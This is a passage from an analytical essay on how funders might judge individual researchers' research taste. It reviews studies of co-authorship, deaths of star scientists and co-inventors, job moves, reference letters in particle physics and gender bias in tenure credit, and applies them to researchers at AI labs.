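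| Very large | The higher index only | 41 | 410 |
| 1 | Ordinary average | 22.6 | 207 |
| Close to 0 | Geometric average | 13.0 | 41 |
| −1 | Harmonic average | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| −1.49 | Slightly lower than the harmonic average | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Very negative | The lower index only | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Jones and Ahmadpoor tracked people across 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. The median estimate of ρ was −1.49 for papers and −0.95 for patents, which puts real teams near the bottom of the table, where the weaker member matters most. The median β₂ for papers was 2.05.

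This makes it hard for a funder to recognise exceptional people from joint papers. With ρ at −1, a researcher with an index of 2 and one with an index of 20 can expect about 7.5 citations for a joint paper. Replacing the stronger partner with someone whose index is 200 raises that only to about 8.1.

Estimating the stronger partner's index from the pair's citations is therefore very unreliable. If the weaker partner's index is 2 and the pair's papers average 7 citations, the stronger partner's index comes out at about 12. If the papers average 8, it comes out at 80. Above 8.2, no index is high enough to fit. Citation counts easily vary by more than this for reasons unrelated to either author.

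Papers with strong colleagues are more informative. If the researchers at 20 and 200 each write with someone at 20, they can expect 41 and 75 citations, a difference that a handful of papers might reveal. The method might not be able to identify an outstanding professor who publishes only with beginners. Fortunately, Jones and Ahmadpoor also found that people tend to team up with others of similar citation impact in every field they studied.

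The formula also helps explain why team papers do better on average but not always. With ρ = −1 and β₂ = 2.05, a joint paper gets more citations than the stronger partner would get alone only if the stronger partner's index is less than about 3.1 times the weaker partner's.

Jones and Ahmadpoor call their estimates descriptive, and there is more than one way to explain them. A weak partner may spoil a paper, for example by running an experiment badly. But strong researchers might also save their best ideas for papers with strong colleagues and give students safer problems. In that case, the papers with students would get fewer citations partly because of the strong partner's choice of problem, and replacing the student would not improve them much.

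Jones and Ahmadpoor found that the index predicted the citations of papers and patents left out of the estimation more accurately than existing measures did. It was also better at identifying which scholars were members of the US National Academy of Sciences. The citation test is more useful to a funder because it shows that the index can predict results that weren't used to estimate it. The academy test has the same weakness as Shen and Barabási's Nobel test, since academy elections presumably depend partly on reputation too.

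### Economists and inventors

Bonhomme instead asks how much of the variation in results comes from differences between people. His main sample covers economics journal articles with at most three authors from 1995 to 1999, and he measures each article by its journal's quality. A second sample covers US patents in computers and communications from the same years, and he measures each patent by its later citations.

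His first model adds up the authors' effects, as in the example with A, B and C, and then multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on team size. The factor for two economists is 0.67, so if each could produce an article worth 10 alone, they can expect to produce one worth 13.4 together.

The first three rows of the table show the shares of variation that Bonhomme's estimates imply. They don't add up to exactly 100%, because he corrects the components for noise. The last row is a further calculation from the same estimates.

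| | Economists: one author | Two | Three | Inventors: one inventor | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between people | 34% | 19% | 14% | 38% | 32% | 19% |
| Similar people working together | – | 17% | 20% | – | 6% | 12% |
| Everything else | 67% | 51% | 54% | 62% | 51% | 51% |
| Works needed to match the evidence from one solo work | 1 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 1 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

Even for solo articles, differences between authors explain only about a third of the variation in journal quality. The rest includes luck and anything particular to one project, such as an unusually good idea. The model measures whether a person's results are consistently better, so someone who has one brilliant idea in five years gets little credit for it.

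The last row compares how much a funder can learn about X from different kinds of article, assuming it already knows how good X's co-authors are. In a two-author economics article, the model multiplies X's effect by 0.67, while the variance of everything else rises from about 64 to 83. The information about X is proportional to the square of the multiplier divided by that variance, so about three such articles provide as much evidence as one solo article. With three authors, it takes about six. In practice the funder also has to estimate how good the co-authors are, so joint articles are even less informative.

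The method therefore needs a fairly long record for each researcher to be informative. Bonhomme required at least five articles per author, which cut the sample from 62,615 economists to 6,509. When he instead included everyone whose individual effect could be separated using the data, 44,852 remained, but the estimates were much noisier. Noise can be mistaken for talent because it exaggerates the estimated differences between economists. Before correction, these differences were about a third too large for solo articles and nearly twice as large as they should have been for articles with three authors. A funder who ranked researchers by uncorrected estimates would put too many lucky people near the top, especially people with short records.

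Bonhomme's correction applies to the overall amount of variation, though, and doesn't turn a noisy estimate for one person into a reliable one.

### When an effect depends on the partner

The additive model rules out complementarity, so Bonhomme also fitted a model that sorts economists into a few types and estimates the output of every combination. It covers articles with one or two authors. These are some of his results with four types:

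| Author's type | Alone | With a type 3 partner | With a type 4 partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 2.44 | 11.27 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 3.81 | 10.12 |
| 4 | 14.94 | 10.12 | 23.34 |

When a type 4 economist replaces a type 3 economist in a two-author team, output rises by 6.3 if the remaining partner is type 3 and by 13.2 if the partner is type 4. The replacement adds about twice as much in the second case, so we cannot measure the newcomer's contribution with a single number.

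Types 1 and 2 also change places, with type 1 doing slightly worse alone but much better with a type 4 partner, so even a solo record can be a poor guide to what someone will do in a team. But this result may not be very solid. In another version of the model, teams of types 1 and 4 hardly exist, and Bonhomme warns against trusting the estimated gains from them. Jones and Ahmadpoor's formula, with ρ at −1 and β₂ at 2.05, would give such a team only about 2.3. The two results differ greatly on whether a weak partner holds back a strong one, although one is based on journal quality and the other on citations.

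These interactions explain only about 1.5% to 2.5% of the variation among economists' articles, so the additive model may be good enough for comparing most of them. It is least accurate when two very strong researchers work together, which is a problem for person-based funders because they are mostly interested in very strong researchers.

More encouragingly for funders, Bonhomme found that inventors he had classified as strong using 1995–1999 data still did better when he looked at their patents from 2000 to 2005. Pairs of strong inventors did best, although the differences between types were smaller than in the earlier period. This lasting advantage could come from the inventors or their circumstances, and some of it could be due to their employers, since he did not use information about the firms.

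### Joining a project that is already going well

All of these estimates depend on how people come to work together. Bonhomme assumes that, after accounting for how good the people are, team formation is unrelated to a project's luck. He calls this assumption restrictive and says it fails if people have information about a project before they join.

Suppose X has an average effect on any project but joins only those whose early experiments look promising. If these projects would have scored 5 points above average without X, the method will overestimate X's effect by about 5 points.

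But if X can tell from ambiguous early results which projects will succeed, that is research taste. A funder would be glad to find such a person, even though X's effect on the projects is zero in the usual sense. However, the method can't distinguish X from someone whose manager always puts them on the most promising project, because both would have the same record.

### Assigning people to teams at random

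One solution is to assign people to teams at random, so that neither they nor a manager can choose promising teams. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, did this in a laboratory experiment. Participants first took individual tests on three kinds of problem: memorising words, images and stories, finding the highest value of an unknown function by guessing, and recognising patterns in shapes. Over two lab visits, each participant then solved similar problems in four random groups of three. The final sample had 255 people.

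Weidmann and Deming used the individual scores to predict how well each group would do. They then looked for people whose groups consistently beat the prediction, and called them team players. An increase of one standard deviation in their team-player index raised group performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of a person's own skill at the task. The team players also improved their groups' performance on a fourth task, code-breaking, which Weidmann and Deming had not used to build the index.

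Some people make a team better in ways that their individual test scores don't reveal. Neither IQ, personality, education nor gender predicted who these people were once Weidmann and Deming accounted for task skill, but a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes did. There was also some evidence that they made their teammates try harder, since their groups were more likely to keep working until time ran out.

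The experiment shows that an individual effect may have little to do with choosing well. A person can raise a team's results by making good decisions, by being skilled, or by being someone others like to work hard for. The last of these still matters to a funder, because a researcher with a grant may hire a team, but it is a poor reason to trust that person's choice of problem.

These tasks also had right answers and took minutes, whereas research taste concerns open-ended choices. Weidmann and Deming think their method would extend to more complicated work outside the lab, and a fellowship programme could probably try it by rotating new researchers through randomly assigned teams. But in rotations of a few weeks, the fellows would mostly work on problems that somebody else had chosen, and four rotations of a year each would take as long as a doctorate.

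### Inventors and their firms

A researcher's record also reflects the organisation where they work. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2020) compares the influence of inventors and firms using 37 years of US patents. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, the data cover over 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed US companies. As with co-authors, if none of a firm's inventors ever leave, nobody can tell how much of their output to credit to the firm.

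Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues estimate that inventors' human capital, meaning the skills and knowledge they carry with them, is 5 to 10 times as important as firms' capabilities in explaining the variation in inventors' output. At first sight, this strongly supports funding people.

However, a factor can be necessary for output without explaining why output varies. Suppose every firm has a laboratory that adds 50 units to each inventor's output, and the inventors themselves add between 0 and 20. The laboratories account for most of the output but none of the variation, because every inventor has one. An inventor who left to work alone would lose the 50 units. Similarly, computing power could be essential to every result from an AI lab and still explain little of the difference between researchers at labs that all have plenty of it. A researcher who moves to a small independent group on a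 personal grant may face a much bigger change than an inventor who moves from one listed company to another.

Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues also found that highly talented inventors are attracted to firms that employ other talented inventors but have weak inventive capabilities. If the same is true of AI researchers, a well-known lab may have strong researchers partly because they wanted to work with each other. A grant that takes one of them out of the lab would then separate that person from colleagues they valued and whose help their results may have depended on.

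### Large and stable teams at AI labs

The estimates from Jones and Ahmadpoor cover teams of up to eight people and papers published no later than 2005. "Towards Monosemanticity" has 24 authors and the AlphaFold 2 paper has 34, and ρ may be different for teams that large. One weak member may do little harm in a large team because others can take over the work, or one bad decision by a lead could ruin everyone else's contribution.

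One person's effect is probably harder to see in a bigger team, whatever the right formula is. In Bonhomme's additive model, an article with three authors provides only about a sixth as much evidence as a solo article. His method also ignores hierarchy, so it treats a lead who set the direction and a colleague who ran one evaluation as having the same kind of input.

Researchers at AI labs do move between projects. Joshua Batson, for example, is named in both of the Anthropic contribution statements discussed earlier. But they usually move within one company, which supplies the models, computers and software for all the projects. A lab that adds 50 points to every paper by a team of ten would produce the same results as one that adds nothing and employs ten people who are each better by 5 points. Comparing colleagues as they change teams may show that one adds more than another, but it can't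 show what either would achieve outside the lab, which a funder also wants to know.

The records are also short. Bonhomme used five-year periods because he had to assume that a person's ability stays constant, and taste presumably improves with practice. A researcher who has been at a lab for three years and is an author on four large papers would not meet his minimum of five papers. If the funder waits for more papers, the early ones become weaker evidence of the researcher's current judgment.

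Labs could estimate individual effects somewhat better than outsiders can. A lab knows who worked on the projects it abandoned or never published, and which authors spent a year on a paper and which spent a week. It could also record why people joined each project, which would help distinguish people who chose good projects from people who were assigned to them.

Even with better data, citations would be a flawed measure of taste, because they measure impact, and taste is only one of its causes. An engineer who writes excellent code could raise the citations of every paper they work on without choosing any of the problems. A researcher who correctly shows that a popular technique doesn't work may get few citations for it. A funder could use the method to estimate more precisely how much a person's presence improves results, but not to tell whether that person's judgment is the reason.

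Team leads are especially hard to assess this way. If a lead is an author on all of a team's papers, there are no papers without them to compare, so the method can't separate their effect from the team's until the lead or the team works without the other.

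## Evidence from departures, deaths and job moves

When someone leaves a team, we can see how the team does without the person and how the person does without the team.

Both comparisons measure everything the person brought, including labour, technical skill, contacts, reputation and taste. Suppose one of the six people on the deception detector team leaves and nobody replaces them. If all six did equal work and output depends only on work, output falls by about 17%, even if the person who left had no better judgment than anyone else. A fall of that size after the lead left would therefore be weak evidence of the lead's taste.

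The effects of good taste can also continue after the person leaves the team. A lead who picks an excellent problem in January and leaves in March may give the team two more good years. Anyone comparing the team's results before and after March would conclude that the lead hardly mattered.

People also rarely leave at random. Some leave because a project is failing, in which case the team's results would have got worse anyway. Others get an offer just after a success that was partly luck, and their next project is likely to go less well wherever they are. To avoid these problems, economists look for departures unrelated to how the research was going, and sudden deaths are the clearest cases.

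### The deaths of star scientists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. They started with 10,349 scientists who had stood out for their citations, funding, patents, prizes or membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. The study excluded 136 of them because their colleagues could have seen the death coming.

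They measured the effect on the publications of the stars' co-authors, 5,267 faculty members at US medical schools, and gave more weight to papers in highly cited journals. They matched 96% of these co-authors with someone who had written with a star who did not die. The co-authors in each pair had similar career lengths, publication records and histories of collaboration.

After a star's death, the co-authors' weighted output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group, or by 5.3% excluding papers written with the star. The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant, and output showed no sign of recovering. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the co-authors needed some time to use up the star's last ideas, and that many would not have felt the loss fully until they next applied for a grant.

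The star's closest and most recent collaborators did not do significantly worse than the other co-authors. If the co-authors had suffered because they could not replace the star's skills, these collaborators should have suffered most. Most of the co-authors had no active project with the star, and their last joint paper was, on average, nine years old.

Losing a powerful friend does not seem to explain the decline either. Co-authors fared no worse if the star had trained them or had sat on a panel that awarded government grants. The losses were larger for co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's, though this difference was only just statistically significant. There was weaker evidence that losses were also larger when the star was very highly cited, and no such evidence for stars who were very well funded. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of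 ideas.

This is about as close as the studies of deaths get to isolating taste. If a star was unusually good at seeing which questions were worth asking, people in the same area would probably miss the star's advice most. But much the same would be expected if the star had mastered a difficult technique or drawn attention to the area. Azoulay and colleagues also could not rule out that stars had helped their co-authors with journal editors.

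Another limitation for funders is that the study measures what stars did for other faculty members, many of whom ran their own labs. It might miss the contribution of a scientist who made brilliant choices for one lab but never discussed them with anyone outside it. The loss to the co-authors may also exceed the loss to science, since another group might expand as theirs shrinks.

### The deaths of co-inventors

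Most people a funder considers are not yet stars. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied a much more ordinary group, 4,714 US inventors who died at 60 or younger. Using patent and tax records, they paired each with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents, and treated the living inventor as having died in the same year. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of the inventors who died with 13,350 co-inventors of their living matches.

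The two groups followed similar paths before the deaths and gradually diverged afterwards. Eight years later, inventors who had lost a partner were earning about $7,000 a year (4%) less than they otherwise would have. Their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%.

The patents and citations of the deceased's other colleagues at the same firm instead rose slightly, perhaps because they were more likely to get promotions and resources. If the same thing happens at an AI lab, a funder should be careful about drawing conclusions from how a department does after someone leaves. The department's results could improve because a colleague got the leaver's computing time, even if the leaver had excellent judgment.

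Much of the loss to co-inventors came from joint projects that could no longer happen. Survivors' patents fell by about 9% on average in the years after the death, but by only about 3% excluding patents with the person who died. Survivors who had worked with the deceased for longer lost more earnings. Each extra 1.7 years between the pair's first and last joint patent applications increased the loss by almost half of the average loss.

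Jaravel and colleagues attribute these losses to team-specific capital, skills and knowledge useful only in a particular collaboration. Their results suggest that partners build this capital over several projects, rather than simply being a good fit from the start. So even if a funder could show that one partner, X, made a pair successful, some of what X contributed might be useful only with the other partner, Y. Suppose X has many ideas, most of them bad, and Y has learned over five years which ones to take seriously. If X leaves, both will probably do worse, and neither alone will have all the judgment they had as a pair.

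The study also compared partners who earned different amounts, using earnings as a rough measure of seniority. When the person who died was in the top quarter of earners and the survivor in the bottom quarter, the survivor's earnings fell by an average of about $6,600. When the positions were reversed, the survivor's earnings did not change significantly. On average, senior people seem hard for junior partners to replace, while junior people seem fairly easy for senior partners to replace. That average gives early-career funders little help in finding the people they would most like to find, the rare junior researchers who spot a flaw that would have ruined the project.

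Both studies needed large samples to detect these effects, because random variation would usually hide the effect of a single departure. Suppose a team averages four good results a year, and losing X reduces that to three, a much larger effect than either study found. If the number of results follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the team has about a one in three chance of having at least as many good results in the two years after X leaves as in the two years before.

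### Star analysts who changed firms

The other comparison is between a person's performance before and after they move to a new organisation. Portability is the degree to which their performance persists after the move. If good results come mostly from the person, portability should be high.

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, examined star security analysts, who research companies for investors. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda (2004) describes the data as covering analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. But it depended heavily on where they went and who went with them:

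| Kind of move | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|
| To a firm with weaker capabilities | Among the largest declines |
| Alone, without teammates | Among the largest declines |
| Between firms with equal capabilities | A decline lasting two years |
| To a firm with stronger capabilities | No significant decline |
| With other team members | No significant decline |

Changing firms presumably does not suddenly make an analyst a worse judge of companies, so if performance falls after a move, some of the earlier performance probably depended on the old firm or team. A person-based grant could resemble the kinds of move that went worst, because it often takes a researcher away from both colleagues and equipment.

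However, some decline is likely even if ability is completely portable. Firms tend to hire people after good years, and good years are partly luck. With the invented probabilities used earlier, one success that the funder can trace to X raises the chance that X has good taste to 43%. X's next project has only about a 19% chance of success, even if X takes all of that taste to the new job. If a lab hired 100 people straight after such a success, about 81 would fail on their next project, which could easily look like evidence that taste is not portable.

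Luck alone does not explain why analysts who moved with teammates did better than those who moved alone. But analysts were not randomly assigned to move alone or with teammates. Those whose colleagues will follow them to another firm may be better at the job, or at least at managing people. Few analysts may also have moved with teammates, in which case even a fairly large decline in their performance might not have been statistically significant.

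If X and four colleagues move to a new lab and do well there, a funder has good evidence that the group can work well elsewhere, but still can't tell from their results which of the five is making the important choices.

### Surgeons with two hospitals

Heart surgeons allow a cleaner comparison than people who change jobs, because many operate at several hospitals in the same year, with the same age, training and general ability at each. Huckman and Pisano, in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, used patient deaths to measure these surgeons' performance.

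One study found that surgeons did significantly better at a hospital as they performed more operations there, while operations at other hospitals brought no significant improvement. A surgeon's skill therefore seems to be only partly portable. The published version, which Healthcare Economist (2009) quotes, offers preliminary evidence that surgeons benefit from getting to know a particular hospital's "assets".

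The causation may run the other way, because a surgeon who gets better results at one hospital may attract more patients there. Surgery also differs from research in that surgeons perform the same procedure, such as a bypass, many times, while a researcher may never face the same choice of problem twice. Research taste could be more portable than surgical skill if it depends mostly on understanding a field, or less portable if it depends on knowing which experiments a particular lab can run quickly.

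Economists still use this kind of comparison. *The Surgeon Shuffle* (Hiller, 2024) describes Pauline Mourot's study of surgeons who performed bypasses at several hospitals in the same year. AI researchers are harder to compare this way, since few companies would let an employee also work for a competitor. People who split their time between a lab and a university are probably the nearest equivalent, but they often work on different problems in the two places.

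### Replacing a star with the next-best match

If deaths are rare and job moves are not random, researchers can instead simulate departures. Mindruta, Bercovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stars in Their Constellations* for 555 collaborations at a US research university with a well-known medical school. Each collaboration had disclosed an invention to the university between 1988 and 1999. The collaborations involved 1,003 scientists, 248 of whom led at least one. Thirty of these leaders counted as stars because their recent citations put them in the top 5% for their broad field, and they led 105 of the collaborations.

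The method first has to estimate how much value different leaders and teams would create together, including pairs that never formed. Mindruta and colleagues inferred this from who chose to work with whom. If leader P₁ works with team C₁ and leader P₂ works with team C₂, the model assumes that

v(P₁, C₁) + v(P₂, C₂) > v(P₁, C₂) + v(P₂, C₁)

where v is the value that a leader and a team expect to create together. In other words, swapping the two teams would reduce the total value. The model compares pairs in the same broad field and year, and looks for the weights on their characteristics that make as many of these inequalities as possible hold.

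The estimates suggest that highly cited leaders gain more from working with highly cited teams and with teams whose members have written together before. Leaders and teams also do better when they have a similar balance of basic and applied research and a moderate overlap in expertise.

The next step is to remove a star and let everyone else pair up again in the best way available. The fall in total value is the most the star could be contributing. Removing the star's team instead gives the most the team could be contributing. The star's minimum contribution is the value of the collaboration minus the team's maximum, and the team's minimum is calculated the same way. The star "dominates" if the star's minimum is above the team's maximum. This means that removing the team would reduce total value by less than half of what the star and the team create together.

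Suppose star S and team C create 10 together, while another leader, T, works with team D and creates 3. T would also create 3 with C. The result then depends on how well S could do with D:

| | S and D would create 6 | S and D would create 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total value with everyone present | 13 | 13 |
| Total value without S | 3 | 3 |
| Total value without C | 6 | 9 |
| S's possible contribution | 3 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
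| C's possible contribution | 0 to 7 | 0 to 4 |
| Who dominates | Neither | S |

S is the same person in both columns and produces the same result with C. S dominates in the second column only because D is almost as good a partner as C. The shares of Shapley's glove owners changed for the same reason.

On this definition, stars dominated in 15 of their 105 collaborations, or 14.3%, and teams dominated in 10, or 9.5%. In the other 80, the two ranges overlapped. Dominating stars would have lost about 20% of the value by working with their next-best team, and the other stars would have lost about 34%.

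Mindruta and colleagues describe the collaborations without a dominant side as "driven equally" by the star and the team, which is a stronger claim than the method supports. In the first column of the table, S could be contributing anything from 3 to 10, and C anything from 0 to 7. Overlapping ranges like these mean only that the method cannot determine which side contributed more, not that the contributions are equal.

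The estimated values are also only loosely related to whether companies licensed the inventions. Companies licensed 48% of the inventions from the fifth of collaborations with the highest estimated value, and 28% from the lowest fifth. The correlation was 0.14, which suggests that the model captures something real but is too weak to justify trusting the estimate for a single collaboration.

For a funder, the biggest difficulty is that the model describes leaders mainly by their citations and the kinds of work they publish. If two leaders have similar records but one has much better taste, the model will treat each as a good replacement for the other. A leader might also be hard to replace only because nobody else at the university can use an important technique.

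The study is still a useful warning about hiring stars away from their collaborators. In *Is scientific discovery driven by great individuals or by great teams?* (2024), Mindruta advises institutions to help stars bring their teams. INSEAD Knowledge's *How the Right Team Can Outshine Star Power* goes further and recommends putting team building ahead of recruiting top talent. This is harder to justify, because collaborations led by stars created an estimated 43% more value on average than those led by others, although part of the difference comes from stars attracting stronger teams.

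### Moves between AI labs

AI labs competed hard for each other's researchers in 2025 and 2026, and investors backed new companies partly because their founders had worked at well-known labs. At first sight, each move tests whether research taste moves with the researcher. If a researcher was responsible for one lab's success, that lab should do worse after they leave and their next lab should do better.

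It is too early to read the moves this way. Someone who changed labs in the summer of 2025 has been in the new job little more than a year. The fall in output after a star scientist's death took three or four years to show up clearly, and the analysts' decline lasted at least five. AI research may move faster than medicine, but a choice of problem can still take years to produce results, especially in alignment.

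A large pay offer does not show that someone has good taste either. The lab making the offer is predicting what the person will contribute, and it relies on much the same reputations and joint papers as everyone else. The offer may also reflect benefits that a funder of individual researchers has no reason to pay for. A lab might hire X to slow down a competitor, impress investors, or persuade X's friends to follow.

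Even good results at the new lab could be misleading, because X brings information as well as judgment. Suppose X's old team spent two years finding out that nine approaches fail and a tenth works. Even if X doesn't share confidential details, they know to start with the tenth. For the first year or so, X will look like a brilliant judge of approaches, even if a former colleague worked out which one to use. X's later choices are more informative, once the old team's findings no longer help and X has to choose between options that nobody has tried.

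When a researcher changes jobs, several other things usually change at the same time. The researcher may get more computing power, a bigger team and the authority to overrule people, any of which could improve their results without improving their judgment. A move from a large lab to a small organisation could likewise make their results worse even if their taste stayed the same.

The old lab's results are also hard to interpret. The lab will probably replace X, reassign the project or buy more computers, and outsiders may never learn that X's project existed. If the lab keeps improving, it could be because X was unimportant, X left behind good plans, or X's replacement is excellent.

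A better test would compare researchers who accepted an outside offer with similar researchers who received one and stayed. This would reduce the bias from offers that follow a lucky success, since both groups would have had that luck. The test would also record whether each person moved alone, how much their computing budget changed, and who chose their first project at the new lab. Labs have much of this information, but outsiders have only a small and probably unrepresentative part of it.

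New companies might eventually provide better evidence about taste, because a founder has more control over what to work on than most lab employees. But raising a large sum on the strength of a founder's name is evidence of reputation rather than taste. The money also lets the founder hire strong colleagues, who may make many of the key decisions. If three people leave a lab to found a company together, the funder has to work out which of them had the good ideas, just as it did when they were co-authors.

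## References and reputation inside large collaborations

The simplest way to find out who made a decision is to ask the people who were there. Universities, employers and funders do this whenever they request a reference, and they can get answers within days, whereas evidence from a job move takes years. But the answers are useful only if the people asked noticed who decided what, remember it correctly and are willing to tell an outsider.

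Particle physicists depend heavily on such testimony because their author lists are nearly useless for judging individuals. According to Symmetry's *credit where credit due*, the CDF experiment at Fermilab in the US listed all 602 of its members on its papers in alphabetical order. The first author, Aaltonen, spent most of his time processing raw data for other groups. Harmonic counting would give him 14% of the credit for every paper and the last author 0.02%. Readers could not tell who had come up with the ideas, built the detector or analysed the results, and some of the people listed might not have read the paper.

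### What physicists think of the system

In autumn 2018, the European Committee for Future Accelerators (ECFA), which does long-term planning for particle physics, surveyed physicists about how large collaborations recognise individual work. About 1,350 people answered. CERN Courier's *Standing out from the crowd* (2019) reports that over 80% of them worked on experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, and 44% had permanent jobs. About 300 were PhD students and 440 were postdocs or junior staff. For most questions, respondents rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, which ECFA (2018) converted into scores from −2 to +2.

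In *Recognition of Individuals in Large Collaborations*, a talk on the findings, Bentvelsen (2018) was surprised that physicists at every career stage, in both small and large collaborations, supported listing all members alphabetically. They seem to have wanted the author list to show who belonged to the collaboration, and relied on other signals to show who had done what.

Respondents were less satisfied with some of those other signals. People in larger collaborations were less likely to agree that the rules for conference speakers let them be creative and show their talents. Respondents saw being chosen as a convenor, who coordinates a working group, as an important sign of success. But most early-career respondents were neutral or disagreed when asked whether the selection process was transparent and accessible. Respondents also doubted that people outside the field had enough information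 to assess them.

The survey measured how recognised people felt, which may differ from how accurately their colleagues judged them. Bentvelsen also warns that the respondents may not represent the whole field, since people with permanent jobs were overrepresented.

In *Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update* (2025), 81% of early-career researchers felt heard in their local research group, but only 54% felt heard in their collaboration. Colleagues who don't listen to someone's suggestions probably won't remember them, so a funder may get a better reference from a local supervisor than from the famous head of the collaboration.

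### Notes, posts, talks and letters

After the survey, the 2020 European strategy for particle physics recommended that large collaborations do more to recognise people who develop and maintain experiments, computing and software. Boumediene, Gangler and colleagues (2022), in *Recognition of Individuals in Large Collaborations*, then collected the methods collaborations already used for this. They approached 81 collaborations with at least 40 members, and 64 took part.

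Many of these collaborations write analysis notes, the long internal documents behind their much shorter papers. A note usually names only the people who did the analysis, so it can narrow the list of people who might have made a key decision from thousands to a small group. Most collaborations refuse to publish their notes because they worry that readers will find mistakes, that rival experiments will publish first, and that members will compete to write notes while people working on the detector get no similar visibility. Some let applicants show the notes privately to a selection committee, which avoids most of these problems. Others let their publication board write a statement naming a paper's key contributors.

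Leadership posts provide a different kind of information, because the people who choose the leaders have often seen the candidates work. Large particle physics collaborations usually elect their spokesperson, the overall leader. For convenors, they generally ask members for nominations, then a coordinator proposes someone and a board approves the choice. However, many collaborations said that their main aim was to fill a role, and that they also considered things like nationality, gender and career needs. A convenor may also have been chosen for being good at running meetings. None of the particle physics collaborations had a procedure for explaining to outside evaluators what a convenor does.

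Large collaborations tend to use rankings to choose conference speakers, and in some, technical work improves a member's ranking. But some speakers' committees also give priority to young researchers or consider members' job situations, so being chosen may reflect need as well as merit. The talk often shows little of the speaker's judgment, because the collaboration has to approve the results and may require rehearsals. Boumediene and colleagues propose adding talks in which speakers present their own interpretations of the experiment's data.

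IUPAP (2008), the international physics union, recommended using more prizes to make individuals known outside their collaborations. Some collaborations avoid prizes because they don't want members to compete. Outsiders also can't easily tell how selective an internal prize is.

Evaluators outside a collaboration often rely on reference letters for this information. But in a collaboration of thousands, the senior person writing the letter may have seen little of the applicant's work. One large collaboration therefore keeps an internal database of members' technical, software and analysis work, which letter writers can consult. Boumediene and colleagues also want senior scientists to stay active in the working groups so they can see how younger members perform. Summarizing one group of replies, they add that collaborations should take care to promote bright people "and not only people with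 more social abilities".

Some funders don't accept reference letters from anyone who has published with the applicant. The rule is meant to prevent bias, but in a collaboration that lists everyone on every paper, it excludes almost everyone who has seen the applicant work. The remaining referees may be impartial, but they know the applicant mostly by reputation, so their letters are likely to repeat the Matthew effect.

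Collaborations may also overestimate how well they recognise their own members. Those in astroparticle physics, which studies particles from space, broadly agreed that they had little or no problem internally and that the difficulty was convincing outsiders. But in the few that had surveyed their members, only about half of the respondents were satisfied, though these surveys were not always representative.

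Even a well-informed referee may have little to report about taste. Boumediene and colleagues heard the complaint that members sometimes have limited room for creativity because they have to follow procedures developed by earlier analysts. Someone who carries out an analysis this way perfectly has shown skill and care, but has made few open-ended choices. A reference from a large physics collaboration could therefore be honest, detailed and full of praise, and still give a person-based funder little evidence of taste.

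### How tenure committees treat joint papers

Evaluators who don't know what each author did have to guess, and their guesses can be biased. *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues, 2020) examined 613 economists who came up for tenure at the top 35 US economics departments between 1985 and 2014. The men and women had published similar numbers of papers, but about 73% of the men received tenure, compared with 52% of the women.

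Sarsons and colleagues estimated how much each additional paper was associated with a higher chance of tenure, after accounting for differences in journal quality, citations, field, department and several other factors. The table gives the increases in percentage points:

| Additional paper | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Written with any co-authors | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Written only with men | 7.8 | 1.8 |
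| Written only with women | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Written with both men and women | 8.2 | 11.3 |

The first two rows come from one model and the rest from another. The figures for women in the last two rows are imprecise because few papers fall into those categories. But the contrast in the third row is large. A paper written only with men was worth less than a quarter as much to a woman as to a man.

After similar adjustments, women who had written all their papers alone received tenure at about the same rate as men. Among economists who had co-authored everything, the rates were about 72% for men and 37% for women. Sarsons and colleagues estimate that if women's papers had counted the same way as men's, the gap in tenure rates would have been 8.5 percentage points smaller, a reduction of about 39% from the original 22 points.

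The committees also seem to have given men too much credit in total. If two men each gain 7.4 points from a joint paper, and a paper written alone is worth 9.5, together they get more than one and a half times the credit of a sole author. A tenure committee could easily miss this, because it usually considers one author at a time.

One objection is that women might have contributed less to the papers they wrote with men. Sarsons and colleagues acknowledge that CV data can't rule this out. They found some signs that women who co-authored and were denied tenure went on to publish more solo papers in high-ranking journals than men who were denied tenure, but these estimates are imprecise. So they also ran two experiments.

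In the first experiment, participants saw two people's quiz scores, either separately or only as a combined total, and predicted how each person would do on future quizzes. When they saw only the total for a quiz on a stereotypically male topic, they expected the woman to do worse than the man. On stereotypically female topics, they expected the two to do equally well, although women tended to score higher. Showing participants how men and women had scored raised their predictions for women on the female topics, but the gap on male topics remained. In the second experiment, human resources staff allocated credit, and differences in how they did so came largely from their beliefs about how well men and women perform.

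Such beliefs can be right on average and still wrong about an individual. A funder who fills gaps in the record with assumptions about who usually has the ideas will tend to overlook people who don't fit those assumptions.

The experiments are much simpler than real tenure decisions, and neither tested reference letters. But US tenure committees normally read letters from outside experts, and the gap appeared anyway. A letter can correct a committee's guess only if the writer knows what happened and isn't also guessing.

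### How much a reference is worth

To estimate what a reference adds, we can return to the invented example of five equally likely deciders, in which one success raises the estimated probability that X has good taste from 20% to 25%. The funder then asks a colleague which of the five made the decision, and the colleague names X.

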